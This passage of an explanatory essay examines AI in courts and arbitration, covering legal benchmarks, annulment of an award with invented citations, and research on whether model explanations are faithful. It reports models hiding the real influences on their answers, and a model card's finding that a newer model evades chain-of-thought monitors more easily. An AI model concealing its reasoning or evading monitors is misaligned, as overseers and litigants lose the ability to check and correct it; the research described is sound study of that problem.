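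The models' citations were weaker than their answers. On the single-country questions, the three leading models scored only 46 to 61 out of 100 for citing the right authorities. Because the questions always name the legal systems involved, the test doesn't measure whether a model can work out which one governs.

A Polish study provides a more realistic test, although its scores are now mostly out of date because the models date from 2025 or earlier. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. One of them, Bielik, is a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The models took the exam after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits. They used a search system that supplied legal commentary and past rulings, and nobody corrected their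 answers.

The exam consisted of 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment on a case in which a public buyer had rejected a bid. The researchers left out the interview. The official examiners marked the judgments. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
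|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8/100 | 85/100 |

Claude's score of 40 per cent is misleading because a request limit allowed it to answer only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. For the judgments, the pass mark was 50. The examiners gave all three models zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. Claude reached a largely correct result but cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 wrote at length about a problem that wasn't in the case.

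The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. They denied this, pointing to how far the work fell below that of human candidates, and bias is unlikely to explain the difference between zero and 28. The study included only one written case and no comparable exam in English, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to Polish law and how much to the difficulty of writing a judgment. A newer model might mark better than GPT-4o did, but a court that relies on automatic marking should first compare a sample of the marks with those of local lawyers. Courts in small legal systems may be most tempted to skip this check, because they have fewer experts to ask.

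The study also supports using models for mechanical work. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 past cases with about 98 per cent accuracy.

The way researchers test models may favour some legal systems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) notes that a widely used structure for legal reasoning (issue, rule, application, conclusion) suits common law systems, such as those of England and the US, better than civil law systems, such as Germany's.

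### What a better database would fix

Checking a complete database of Polish statutes would have shown that the articles Claude cited do not exist, and a database of Chinese statutes that kept superseded versions would help with the 2019 contract. Better databases would also reduce the inequality that Vos describes, at least in countries whose courts publish their judgments.

Giving a model more documents doesn't always improve its answers, though. On questions from earlier Polish exams, the full search system raised the three models' average score from 71 to 84 per cent. On the 2025 exam it raised GPT-4.1's score by only two points, and one version of a simpler system lowered Claude's from 64 to 54 per cent. Karp and colleagues explain that their search looked for similar wording, so it could return a provision from an unrelated statute. Yang and colleagues also gave models retrieved legal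 sources and found only limited gains in answers that were both correct and properly supported.

The official text can be misleading. The preamble to Rome I, *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), states that the United Kingdom is not taking part and is not bound. The UK opted in later that year and has kept its own version since leaving the EU. An AI tool that retrieved the EU's original text perfectly could still lead an English judge to conclude, wrongly, that the regulation was irrelevant.

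The courts in Antwerp had the same contract and the same statute and still disagreed, so a database would not have settled the argument. For questions like that, a tool would be more useful if it presented the best case for each classification and then worked out the result under each law. If eleven weeks is too long under both countries' laws, the café owner wins, and in many courts the judge could leave the governing law undecided.

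## Enforcing a decision that AI helped to make

Suppose the café owner wins and the manufacturer refuses to pay. If a court decided the case, the manufacturer can usually appeal on the ground that the judge got the law wrong, and the appeal court can correct a mistake that came from an AI tool like any other. If the contract sent disputes to an arbitrator instead, the manufacturer normally has no appeal, and to escape the award it must challenge how the arbitrator reached the decision.

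### How an award becomes enforceable

The main treaty on awards is the United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1959), which lawyers call the New York Convention because diplomats adopted it there in 1958. It binds more than 170 countries, and Article III requires their courts to recognise and enforce foreign awards. The owner files the award and the arbitration agreement with a court where the manufacturer has assets. The court doesn't rehear the dispute. To block enforcement, the manufacturer generally has to prove one of the few objections listed in Article V.

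Under Article V(1)(b) of the New York Convention, a court can refuse to enforce an award if a party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case. This ground might apply if the arbitrator privately asked a chatbot how heating elements fail and relied on an answer that neither side had seen. Article V(1)(d) applies if the tribunal or the procedure departed from what the parties agreed, for example if they chose an engineer to decide the dispute and she let an AI model decide it instead. Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy. Courts reserve this ground for extreme cases, such as an award that orders someone to pay a promised bribe.

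The manufacturer can also ask the courts of the seat, the country where the arbitration legally took place, to set the award aside. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template from the UN's trade law commission. Article 34 of the Model Law closely follows the Convention's list. The United States and England have their own statutes. The table shows which provision fits each complaint about AI.

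| Complaint | New York Convention | Model Law | US Federal Arbitration Act | English Arbitration Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party couldn't answer material that came from AI | V(1)(b) | 34(2)(a)(ii) | Section 10(a)(3), misconduct | Section 68, serious irregularity |
| The arbitrator let AI decide | V(1)(d) | 34(2)(a)(iv) | Section 10(a)(4), exceeding powers | Section 68 |
| The award offends public policy | V(2)(b) | 34(2)(b)(ii) | Not listed, though courts have allowed a narrow exception | Section 68 |
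| The arbitrator got the law wrong | None | None | Not listed, though some courts review "manifest disregard of the law" | Section 69, with permission, unless the parties excluded it |

As the last row shows, an award that misstates the law normally stands, so a party who finds an invented case in an award has to show that something worse than a legal mistake happened.

### The award with five invented sources

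The clearest ruling so far is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, which the Quebec Superior Court issued on 22 April 2026. Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults in Montreal. In August 2019 it signed two agreements with a public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec, but its first resident didn't arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted payment for the time in between because it had kept beds available. ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, valued the claim at about C$1,225,000.

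The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under a national agreement that ARIHQ had negotiated, Osman's side then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument about the delay and dismissed the claim in August 2025, without considering whether Osman was owed anything.

To show that the 90-day deadline was valid, the arbitrator cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, and the other four sources did not exist. The references for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The closest real match for the earlier award was a tribunal ruling about a deadline in the Labour Code, but the arbitrator had cited the award to support a deadline in a contract. He relied on no other authorities, and the remaining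 citations in his own award appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award violated public order, Quebec's term for public policy. They relied on the Civil Code, which gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because, even if the arbitrator had misread the Code, a court may annul an award on this ground only when its result conflicts with fundamental principles. This result didn't conflict with them, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a construction contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

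Their second argument was that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI and so hadn't followed the agreed procedure. Santé Québec replied that the use of AI isn't among the grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. He added that writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when she tries to justify it. He also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, which stops an arbitrator from discussing a pending case with outsiders. That point is weaker, because an arbitrator who runs a model on his own computer discloses nothing.

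A breach of procedure leads to annulment only if it is serious, so Sheehan also considered how the breach affected the award. The fake cases were central to the reasoning, and he held that a party could reasonably believe a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

He wrote that arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. An award might survive if AI played a minimal part or the errors concerned a less important issue.

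The weakest step in the judgment is inferring from the invented citations that the arbitrator delegated his decision to AI. He could have concluded for himself that ARIHQ had missed the deadline by about two and a half years, then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would have been careless, but the decision would still have been his. Sheehan had good evidence that the arbitrator never checked his sources, but much less evidence about who reached the conclusion.

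Whether the defect affected the outcome is also debatable. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, which describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award, compares how courts apply Article V(1)(d). Some courts ask whether the defect caused substantial injustice, while others require proof that the result would have been different. Osman might have failed the stricter test, since genuine case law supports deadlines of this kind, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again by citing real cases. But the court heard that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so Osman's defeat was not inevitable.

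### What the Valve case left undecided

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, but the consumer in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of California, had less evidence. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve, which runs the Steam games store, had overcharged him by about $3,267 through anti-competitive conduct. An arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and awarded him nothing in January 2025.

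LaPaglia asked the court to vacate the award, which is the American term for setting it aside. His lawyer argued in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) that the arbitrator had combined the claims without consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share and outsourced his role to AI. According to the petition, the arbitrator wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos and told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last written arguments, following a ten-day hearing with a 2,000-page transcript. The award contained claims about the games industry that, the petition alleges, nobody had put in evidence. A law clerk showed one of these passages to ChatGPT, which replied that AI had probably written it.

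These signs are suggestive at best. Twenty-nine pages in 15 days is about two pages a day, which is manageable for someone who sat through the hearing. Roblox hosts games that its users make, and some of the popular ones are horror games, so the remark about horror content on Roblox need not be a hallucination. The petition calls it one because it describes Roblox as "a children's game with no horror elements". The award's statement that Sony and Microsoft became partners in cloud gaming "just last year" is more suspicious, since the two companies announced that plan in 2019. Still, either a model trained on old articles or an arbitrator who had read one could have written it. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because it relied on faults such as awkward phrasing and redundancy, which are also found in human writing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed]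 His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim iffy partly for this reason.

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding whether any of this had happened. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't give federal courts power to hear such petitions, so LaPaglia needed either an issue of federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. The judge held that she could look only at the petition, not the competition claims behind it, and a petition about an award of zero dollars didn't put $75,000 at stake. LaPaglia argued that his lawyers' fees would exceed that sum if he won a new hearing, but he gave no figures, and the judge held that such fees wouldn't count anyway.

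The order therefore doesn't decide whether an American arbitrator who hands his work to ChatGPT exceeds his powers. Valve told the court that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. As of June 2026, the federal dismissal was the latest entry in Law360's list of its coverage, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). A consumer with a similarly small claim will usually have to take a complaint about AI to a state court.

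### Did the arbitrator use his own judgment?

Long before ChatGPT, losing parties complained that an arbitrator's assistant had written the award. In 1999 a South African arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, asked his trainee Dario Milo to write the first draft of an award. Reynolds had already explained his views of the dispute and how he wanted the award to look, and then restructured and edited the draft. The losing company learned about Milo's part from Reynolds' itemised bill and accused Reynolds of delegating the decision.

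In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa found no misconduct by the arbitrator. Milo (2026) explains in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo expects courts to apply the same principle to AI and to set aside an award if the arbitrator effectively let the tool decide.

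The test transfers well, but the order of work matters more with a model. Reynolds had formed his views before Milo started writing. An arbitrator who uploads the café file and asks for a draft may read a fluent case for the manufacturer before she has formed a view. If she then agrees with it, even she may not know whether good arguments persuaded her or she simply stopped examining the case. Arbitrators also read persuasive documents from the parties' lawyers, but the other side gets to reply to those.

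The South African test is also narrower than Sheehan's approach, because it concerns who decided, while he treated writing the reasons as part of the arbitrator's job. Suppose the arbitrator decides that eleven weeks was too long, lists her grounds, has a model turn them into prose and checks every citation. She has clearly used her own judgment, and Sheehan would probably accept this too, since he allows help with drafting as long as the arbitrator stays responsible. If she doesn't check the citations and they are fake, she could still pass the South African test but lose her award in Quebec.

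Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* takes the stricter view that courts will probably find a breach of the parties' agreement if AI, rather than the arbitrators, produced the legal reasoning in essential parts of an award. This seems too strict when the arbitrator has tested that reasoning against the evidence and adopted it, as judges often adopt an argument from a lawyer's brief, but it is fair when she signs the model's output without testing it.

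### Proving that AI made the decision

After the Quebec ruling, Simson (2026) asked in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. In the Quebec case, Santé Québec had argued that the court needed an expert to find that AI was involved. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, and the citations visibly led to other cases. A South African court was more cautious in *FJL v TGO* in July 2026. It called AI the most plausible explanation for a non-existent case in a judgment, but made no finding that the judge had used it.

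If the Quebec arbitrator had used a research tool connected to a database, he might have got five real cases and an award safe from attack on this ground, even though he would have delegated the decision just as completely. A rule that depends on fake citations mostly catches careless arbitrators. It can even catch the less guilty one, since an arbitrator who thought hard about the case and used a cheap chatbot for the footnotes leaves more evidence than one who had a better model write the whole award. As models invent fewer cases, losing parties will detect fewer delegated decisions, even if arbitrators delegate more.

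Writing style is another kind of evidence, but it may not help even when it is convincing. In the Yukos arbitrations, a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the oil company's former shareholders. Russia hired a linguist, who concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written most of the key sections. In 2020, the Hague Court of Appeal still refused to set the awards aside on that ground, because arbitrators can take responsibility for a text that someone else drafted. A losing party who proves that a model wrote the award would face the same argument.

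Records of the work are better evidence because they can show what happened and when. A chat log could establish whether the arbitrator told the model her conclusion or asked for one. Such logs could make delegation to AI easier to prove than delegation to human assistants, who rarely keep transcripts of their conversations. But the party attacking the award doesn't have the log, and the secrecy of deliberations gives the arbitrator a reason to withhold it. Bills are easier to get, and an arbitrator who charges for only three hours' work on a 2,000-page transcript and a long award could reasonably be asked to explain how she did it in that time.

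The losing party also has to act quickly. Quebec and the United States allow three months to challenge an award, and England normally allows 28 days. Osman and ARIHQ filed their challenges almost three months after the date of their award, which would have been too late in England unless the court extended the time. Many awards are also confidential, so no journalist or rival lawyer will come across the fake case and report it.

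Ordering arbitrators to hand over their logs whenever a party suspects AI use would make challenges easier, but it would hurt the winners of honest awards. In Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), experts already connect AI with a rise in challenges. A manufacturer that owes a café €9,000 could delay payment for months by accusing the arbitrator of using AI. A court can reasonably require specific evidence first, such as a fact or authority in the award that appears nowhere in the case file. Under this threshold, some decisions that arbitrators delegated to AI will stand, particularly the well-written ones.

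### When both sides choose a machine

Secrecy wouldn't be an issue if the café owner and the manufacturer had openly agreed that a machine would decide. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues that parties are free to entrust some or all of the decision to AI, and that they would then have very little room to seek annulment. This is right for complaints about delegation, because Article V(1)(d) protects the parties' agreement, and a machine-made decision complies with that agreement if they chose a machine. The same provision could also help a party who complains that the provider replaced the agreed model with a cheaper one, or that a promised human review never took place.

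The owner could still raise other objections. If the system couldn't open her video of the roaster failing and decided without it, she could argue that she was unable to present her case. The Model Law requires a tribunal to treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case, and the parties can't waive this requirement in advance. If the manufacturer's sister company trained the model, the owner could challenge the model's impartiality. She couldn't object that the model got the law wrong, just as she couldn't with a human arbitrator.

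Some countries require arbitrators to be human, whatever the parties agree. Dutch, Portuguese and Spanish law require an arbitrator to be a natural person, and so does French law for domestic arbitration. Suppose the owner and the manufacturer choose an AI arbitrator with its seat in Lisbon. A Portuguese court could set the award aside, because under the Model Law and statutes like it, an agreement doesn't prevail over a mandatory rule of the seat. A court in another country might reach a different result, because Article V(1)(d) refers first to the parties' agreement and turns to the law of the seat only if there is none. But once a Portuguese court has set the award aside, Article V(1)(e) allows courts in other countries to refuse to enforce it.

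English law does not expressly require an arbitrator to be a natural person. The Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on "his death", which suggests that its drafters assumed arbitrators would be human. A court could treat this as an implied ban on machines or as a sign that nobody had considered them. The parties could avoid the question by appointing a person who signs whatever the model produces. This would formally meet a natural-person requirement, but unless the parties have clearly agreed that she may follow the model without thinking, the loser can rely on the South African test and argue that she never used her own judgment.

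The place of enforcement matters as well as the seat. Suppose the manufacturer's only assets are in a country whose courts regard judging as a human task. A court there could refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, even if the manufacturer didn't raise the point. It might also hold that a program's output isn't an award, since the Convention covers awards that arbitrators make. The argument for enforcement is that courts interpret public policy narrowly and that the two businesses chose this method themselves. ICCA, an international arbitration council, stresses the Convention's "pro-enforcement bias" in its guide for judges. The case for enforcement seems stronger between companies with lawyers, but the Quebec ruling can't settle the question because nobody in that case had agreed to AI.

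If the court does refuse, the owner may still be able to sue the manufacturer for breaking their agreement to obey the result, as people do when they agree to be bound by an expert's valuation and one of them ignores it. But she would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and couldn't use the Convention to enforce the result abroad.

All this assumes that both sides really chose to use the AI system. In a standard-form contract, one side writes the clause and the other accepts it, often without reading it. Valve's terms for Steam sent disputes to "a neutral arbitrator". If they had instead named an AI system chosen by Valve, a player's click on "I agree" would be poor evidence that the player wanted an AI system to decide the dispute.

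Legal systems treat such clauses differently. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court reviewing an award must consider whether the arbitration clause was unfair to the consumer, even if she first objected after losing. English law treats consumer arbitration clauses as unfair for claims of up to £5,000. Canada's Supreme Court refused in 2020 to enforce a clause that would have made an Uber driver pay about US$14,500 to begin an arbitration. American courts are generally more willing to enforce such clauses against consumers. A cheap AI arbitrator would resolve the Uber driver's complaint about cost, and for a $3,267 claim it might be the only affordable way to get any decision, but the objection that one side picked the decision-maker would remain.

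Osman's choice of arbitrator was limited, because an association had negotiated the clause and the agreement offered only ten names. Sheehan still held that the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had selected. On that reasoning, a company can't use an old clause that only says "arbitrator" to replace the human arbitrator with a machine.

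## Giving reasons that can be checked

Someone who suspects that an arbitrator or judge let a model decide can usually examine only the decision itself. If the café owner loses, she can't know what the judge was thinking, but she can read the reasons and see whether they deal with her evidence about the wiring.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) quotes the administrative law scholar Peter Cane on the right to a reasoned decision that "takes proper account of the evidence and addresses the parties' arguments". A losing party who gets such a decision can see that somebody listened, even if she still thinks it is wrong. Reasons also let an appeal court find mistakes. Writing them forces the judge to test her first impression, which is why Justice Sheehan treated it as part of deciding.

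Reasons can do most of this even if they don't describe how the judge actually reached the result. A legal justification shows that the facts and the law support the result, while a causal explanation states what produced it and is faithful if that statement is correct. Suppose a judge rejects the owner's claim because she arrived late and annoyed him, then writes that the engineer blamed her socket in the report. If the engineer did, the judge's reasons are a sound justification but an unfaithful explanation.

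Anyone can test the justification by reading the engineer's report, but testing the explanation would mean rerunning the hearing with an owner who arrives on time. An appeal court mostly needs the justification, but a claimant who suspects her nationality counted against her needs the explanation, because a biased judge can often find respectable grounds for the result he wanted.

### Judges rationalise too

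Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, argued in 1929 that judges decide by "hunching" and that the reasoning appears only in the opinion. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes him alongside a 2007 study in which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 295 sitting judges. Some questions were puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and others resembled problems judges meet in court. The judges relied heavily on intuition for both, although they could override it by thinking harder.

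Judges' decisions also follow patterns that their opinions are unlikely to mention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* matched similar cases and found that each judge reached similar outcomes 76 per cent of the time, but two different judges agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Who heard the case was therefore an important cause of the result, though no judge gives that as a reason. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment didn't mention the defendant's likeability in their reasons either.

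So it would be unfair to reject a model because its reasons may be rationalisations. The case for the human judge has to rest on other people's ability to respond to her reasons and hold her accountable. At the hearing, she can tell the owner's lawyer that the socket worries her, and he can answer before she decides. An appeal court can reverse her, and colleagues will read her judgment and may hold her to it in the next case. If she is corrupt, somebody can remove her from office.

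These safeguards are limited because nobody can cross-examine a judge about her deliberations, and appeal courts mainly test the justification. A well-written rationalisation therefore usually survives. But the safeguards do create consequences for a person who signs a bad justification, and a model faces nothing comparable. A party can question the model, but its answers will be newly generated and may be no more faithful than its first explanation.

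### Testing a model's explanations

Researchers can test models more directly than they can test judges, because they can give a model the same question twice and change one thing. Most of these tests examine the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. Biases like this one reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on model reasoning, reports that the models gave logical-sounding rationales that left out the real cause of their answers.

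In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, which is a reason not to treat length as a sign of care.

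Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer. Another model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and bigger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

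DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent for faithfulness in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention, and the two tests used different grading criteria. When Young graded the same answers by a second method, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent. A court therefore cannot look up a single faithfulness rate for a model.

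The differences between hints matter more for courts. The models acknowledged the hint 79 per cent of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Courts will encounter the last two kinds more often than the first, because case files contain many confident expert opinions and a judge who works on a draft over several days will often show a model its own earlier answer.

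A party to a case also sees less of a model's reasoning than these researchers did. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Courts that use commercial models often can't read the chain of thought at all. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* that OpenAI never released the chain of thought for GPT-5.4, and that the short summary it sometimes provides was empty in up to half of the cases, depending on the prompt.

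In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested one remedy, telling the model to report whatever might have influenced it, on 11 models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with Young's. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. Ordering them to look for hints raised the rate to 100 per cent, but in a separate test without any hints, they still reported one 68.2 per cent of the time. The order also reduced their accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

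Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes in 99.4 per cent of trials. He concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion is too strong, because the question was leading, and models that so readily report hints that don't exist would probably say yes whatever had happened. For the same reason, a judge who asks a chatbot "did the claimant's nationality affect your answer?" learns very little from the reply.

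Newer models still have this problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to tell from its chain of thought what it is doing. Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The more detailed model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

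This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Neither finding concerns legal reasons, but they suggest that waiting for better models may not give courts reasoning they can read with confidence, because a model can become more capable and better behaved while its chain of thought becomes less informative.

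### Do legal citations drive the verdict?

Legal reasons, unlike exam answers, name the rule that supposedly decides the case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the named rule affects the verdict. They gave seven open-weight models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether the state had violated, for example, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They then asked the same question, on the same facts, about Article 3, which forbids torture. Across all their tests, the models named the right legal authority in 67 to 100 per cent of answers. In the tests on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed with the authority only 30 to 77 per cent of the time.

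The gap is less damning than it looks. A prison can violate both articles or neither, so even a perfect judge would often give the same verdict on both. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this. In another test, they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer at most 22 per cent of the time. But the surrounding text stayed the same, and a good lawyer could often work out the correct holding from that text alone.

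The most useful result comes from a control, in which merely rewording the question about Article 8 changed between 14 and 23 per cent of the verdicts, although the law and the facts stayed the same. These figures are rough, with only 30 cases per model, but they suggest that some changes of verdict that look like responses to the law are just responses to wording.

Raina and colleagues looked at quality instead of causes. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of 22 recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students compared them with the Court's own. When the prompt set out the Court's method step by step, the average score the students gave for comprehensiveness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. The model's predictions didn't improve. It matched the Court in 17 of the 22 cases with the detailed prompt and 18 without it, while a program that always answered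 "violation" would have matched the Court in 17.

The model's task was easier than the Court's, because it was given the Court's own summary of the facts and a list of the precedents to cite. Twenty-two cases are also too few to detect a modest improvement. But the students' scores show that better instructions can make reasons look more thorough without making the result any more reliable, so a judge shouldn't trust a draft more just because it goes through every step of the legal test.

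A judge can treat a model's reasons as a proposed justification and check them against the file and the law, even if they don't describe how the model reached its output. To find out whether a suspicious detail influenced the output, she has to change that detail and run the model again.

### When the better advocate wins

A judge should change her mind when she hears a good argument, but if she always sides with the better advocate, the result depends on who could afford one. Suttle and Lillis measured how much models favor the better advocate.

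Suttle and Lillis took 15 hard questions from appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. Suttle and Lillis then drew an argument for each side at random, always from two different advocates, and asked 20 judge configurations who should win. Some configurations used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They ran about 24,000 trials.

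Every advocate appeared on both sides of the cases at random, so each should have won half of its trials if only the merits counted. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent, depending on the judge, and the strongest won between 63 and just over 90 per cent against the weakest. Switching from the worst advocate to the best would therefore raise an average party's chance of winning from 37 to 63 per cent with the least persuadable judge, and from about 10 to about 90 per cent with the most persuadable.

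A low figure isn't always a good sign, as the table shows for five of the 20 configurations. For the second column, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two arguments. For the third, they gave the judge a single argument against the answer it had reached without seeing any arguments.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
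|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column, but it changed its verdict in more than half of the trials when the parties only swapped places. It probably couldn't identify the stronger argument. Gemini had a similar score for a better reason: it usually stayed with its own assessment of the case. A court that chose a model by the first column alone would choose GPT-5 nano, the worst judge in the table.

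Some of the persuasion was legitimate, because better legal content helped. When Suttle and Lillis let an advocate see the arguments that the real lawyers had made, it beat an identical advocate without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who compared the arguments only partly agreed with the models' rankings. Both put GPT-5.1 first, as the models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, whereas the models consistently ranked it least persuasive. The graduates also agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard for assessing the models' rankings.

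The experiment didn't include human judges, who may be just as susceptible to a good lawyer, so it can't show that replacing a judge with a model would make things worse for poor litigants. AI might even help them. A barrister has a huge advantage over a frightened person with no lawyer, but the strongest advocate in this experiment was a commercial model that many people could afford. If both sides used it, much of that advantage would disappear.

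That only works if both sides know they need it. A café owner who writes her own statement in a second language, or uses a free chatbot, may face a company whose lawyers have the newest model and time to refine its output. A human judge who notices that her statement is badly organised can ask what she meant. A model will compare the two sides' texts as written, unless somebody has told it to look for a good point that she made badly. Courts could at least run every disputed question twice, with the parties in each order, and disregard the tool's answer if the winner changes.

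Judges also put pressure on the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 per cent of the time when it received a one-sided argument in a fresh prompt, but 55 per cent of the time when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier answer. So if a judge tells the tool that she disagrees and it then agrees with her, she shouldn't count that as a second opinion.

### From a secret score to a right to an explanation

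In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the answers that went into his score but not how the program weighed them.

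In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year sentence because the score hadn't determined it and the judge had given other reasons. Those reasons may well have justified the sentence, but the complaint was about the score's influence, and they couldn't show how much the score had contributed. The court also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy, but a warning that the method is secret doesn't give a defendant anything to dispute.

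Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct COMPAS's secret method, which suggest that it works roughly like a sum of weighted answers. If so, the company could have explained it on one page. Nobody can do that for a large language model, even with its developer's full cooperation.

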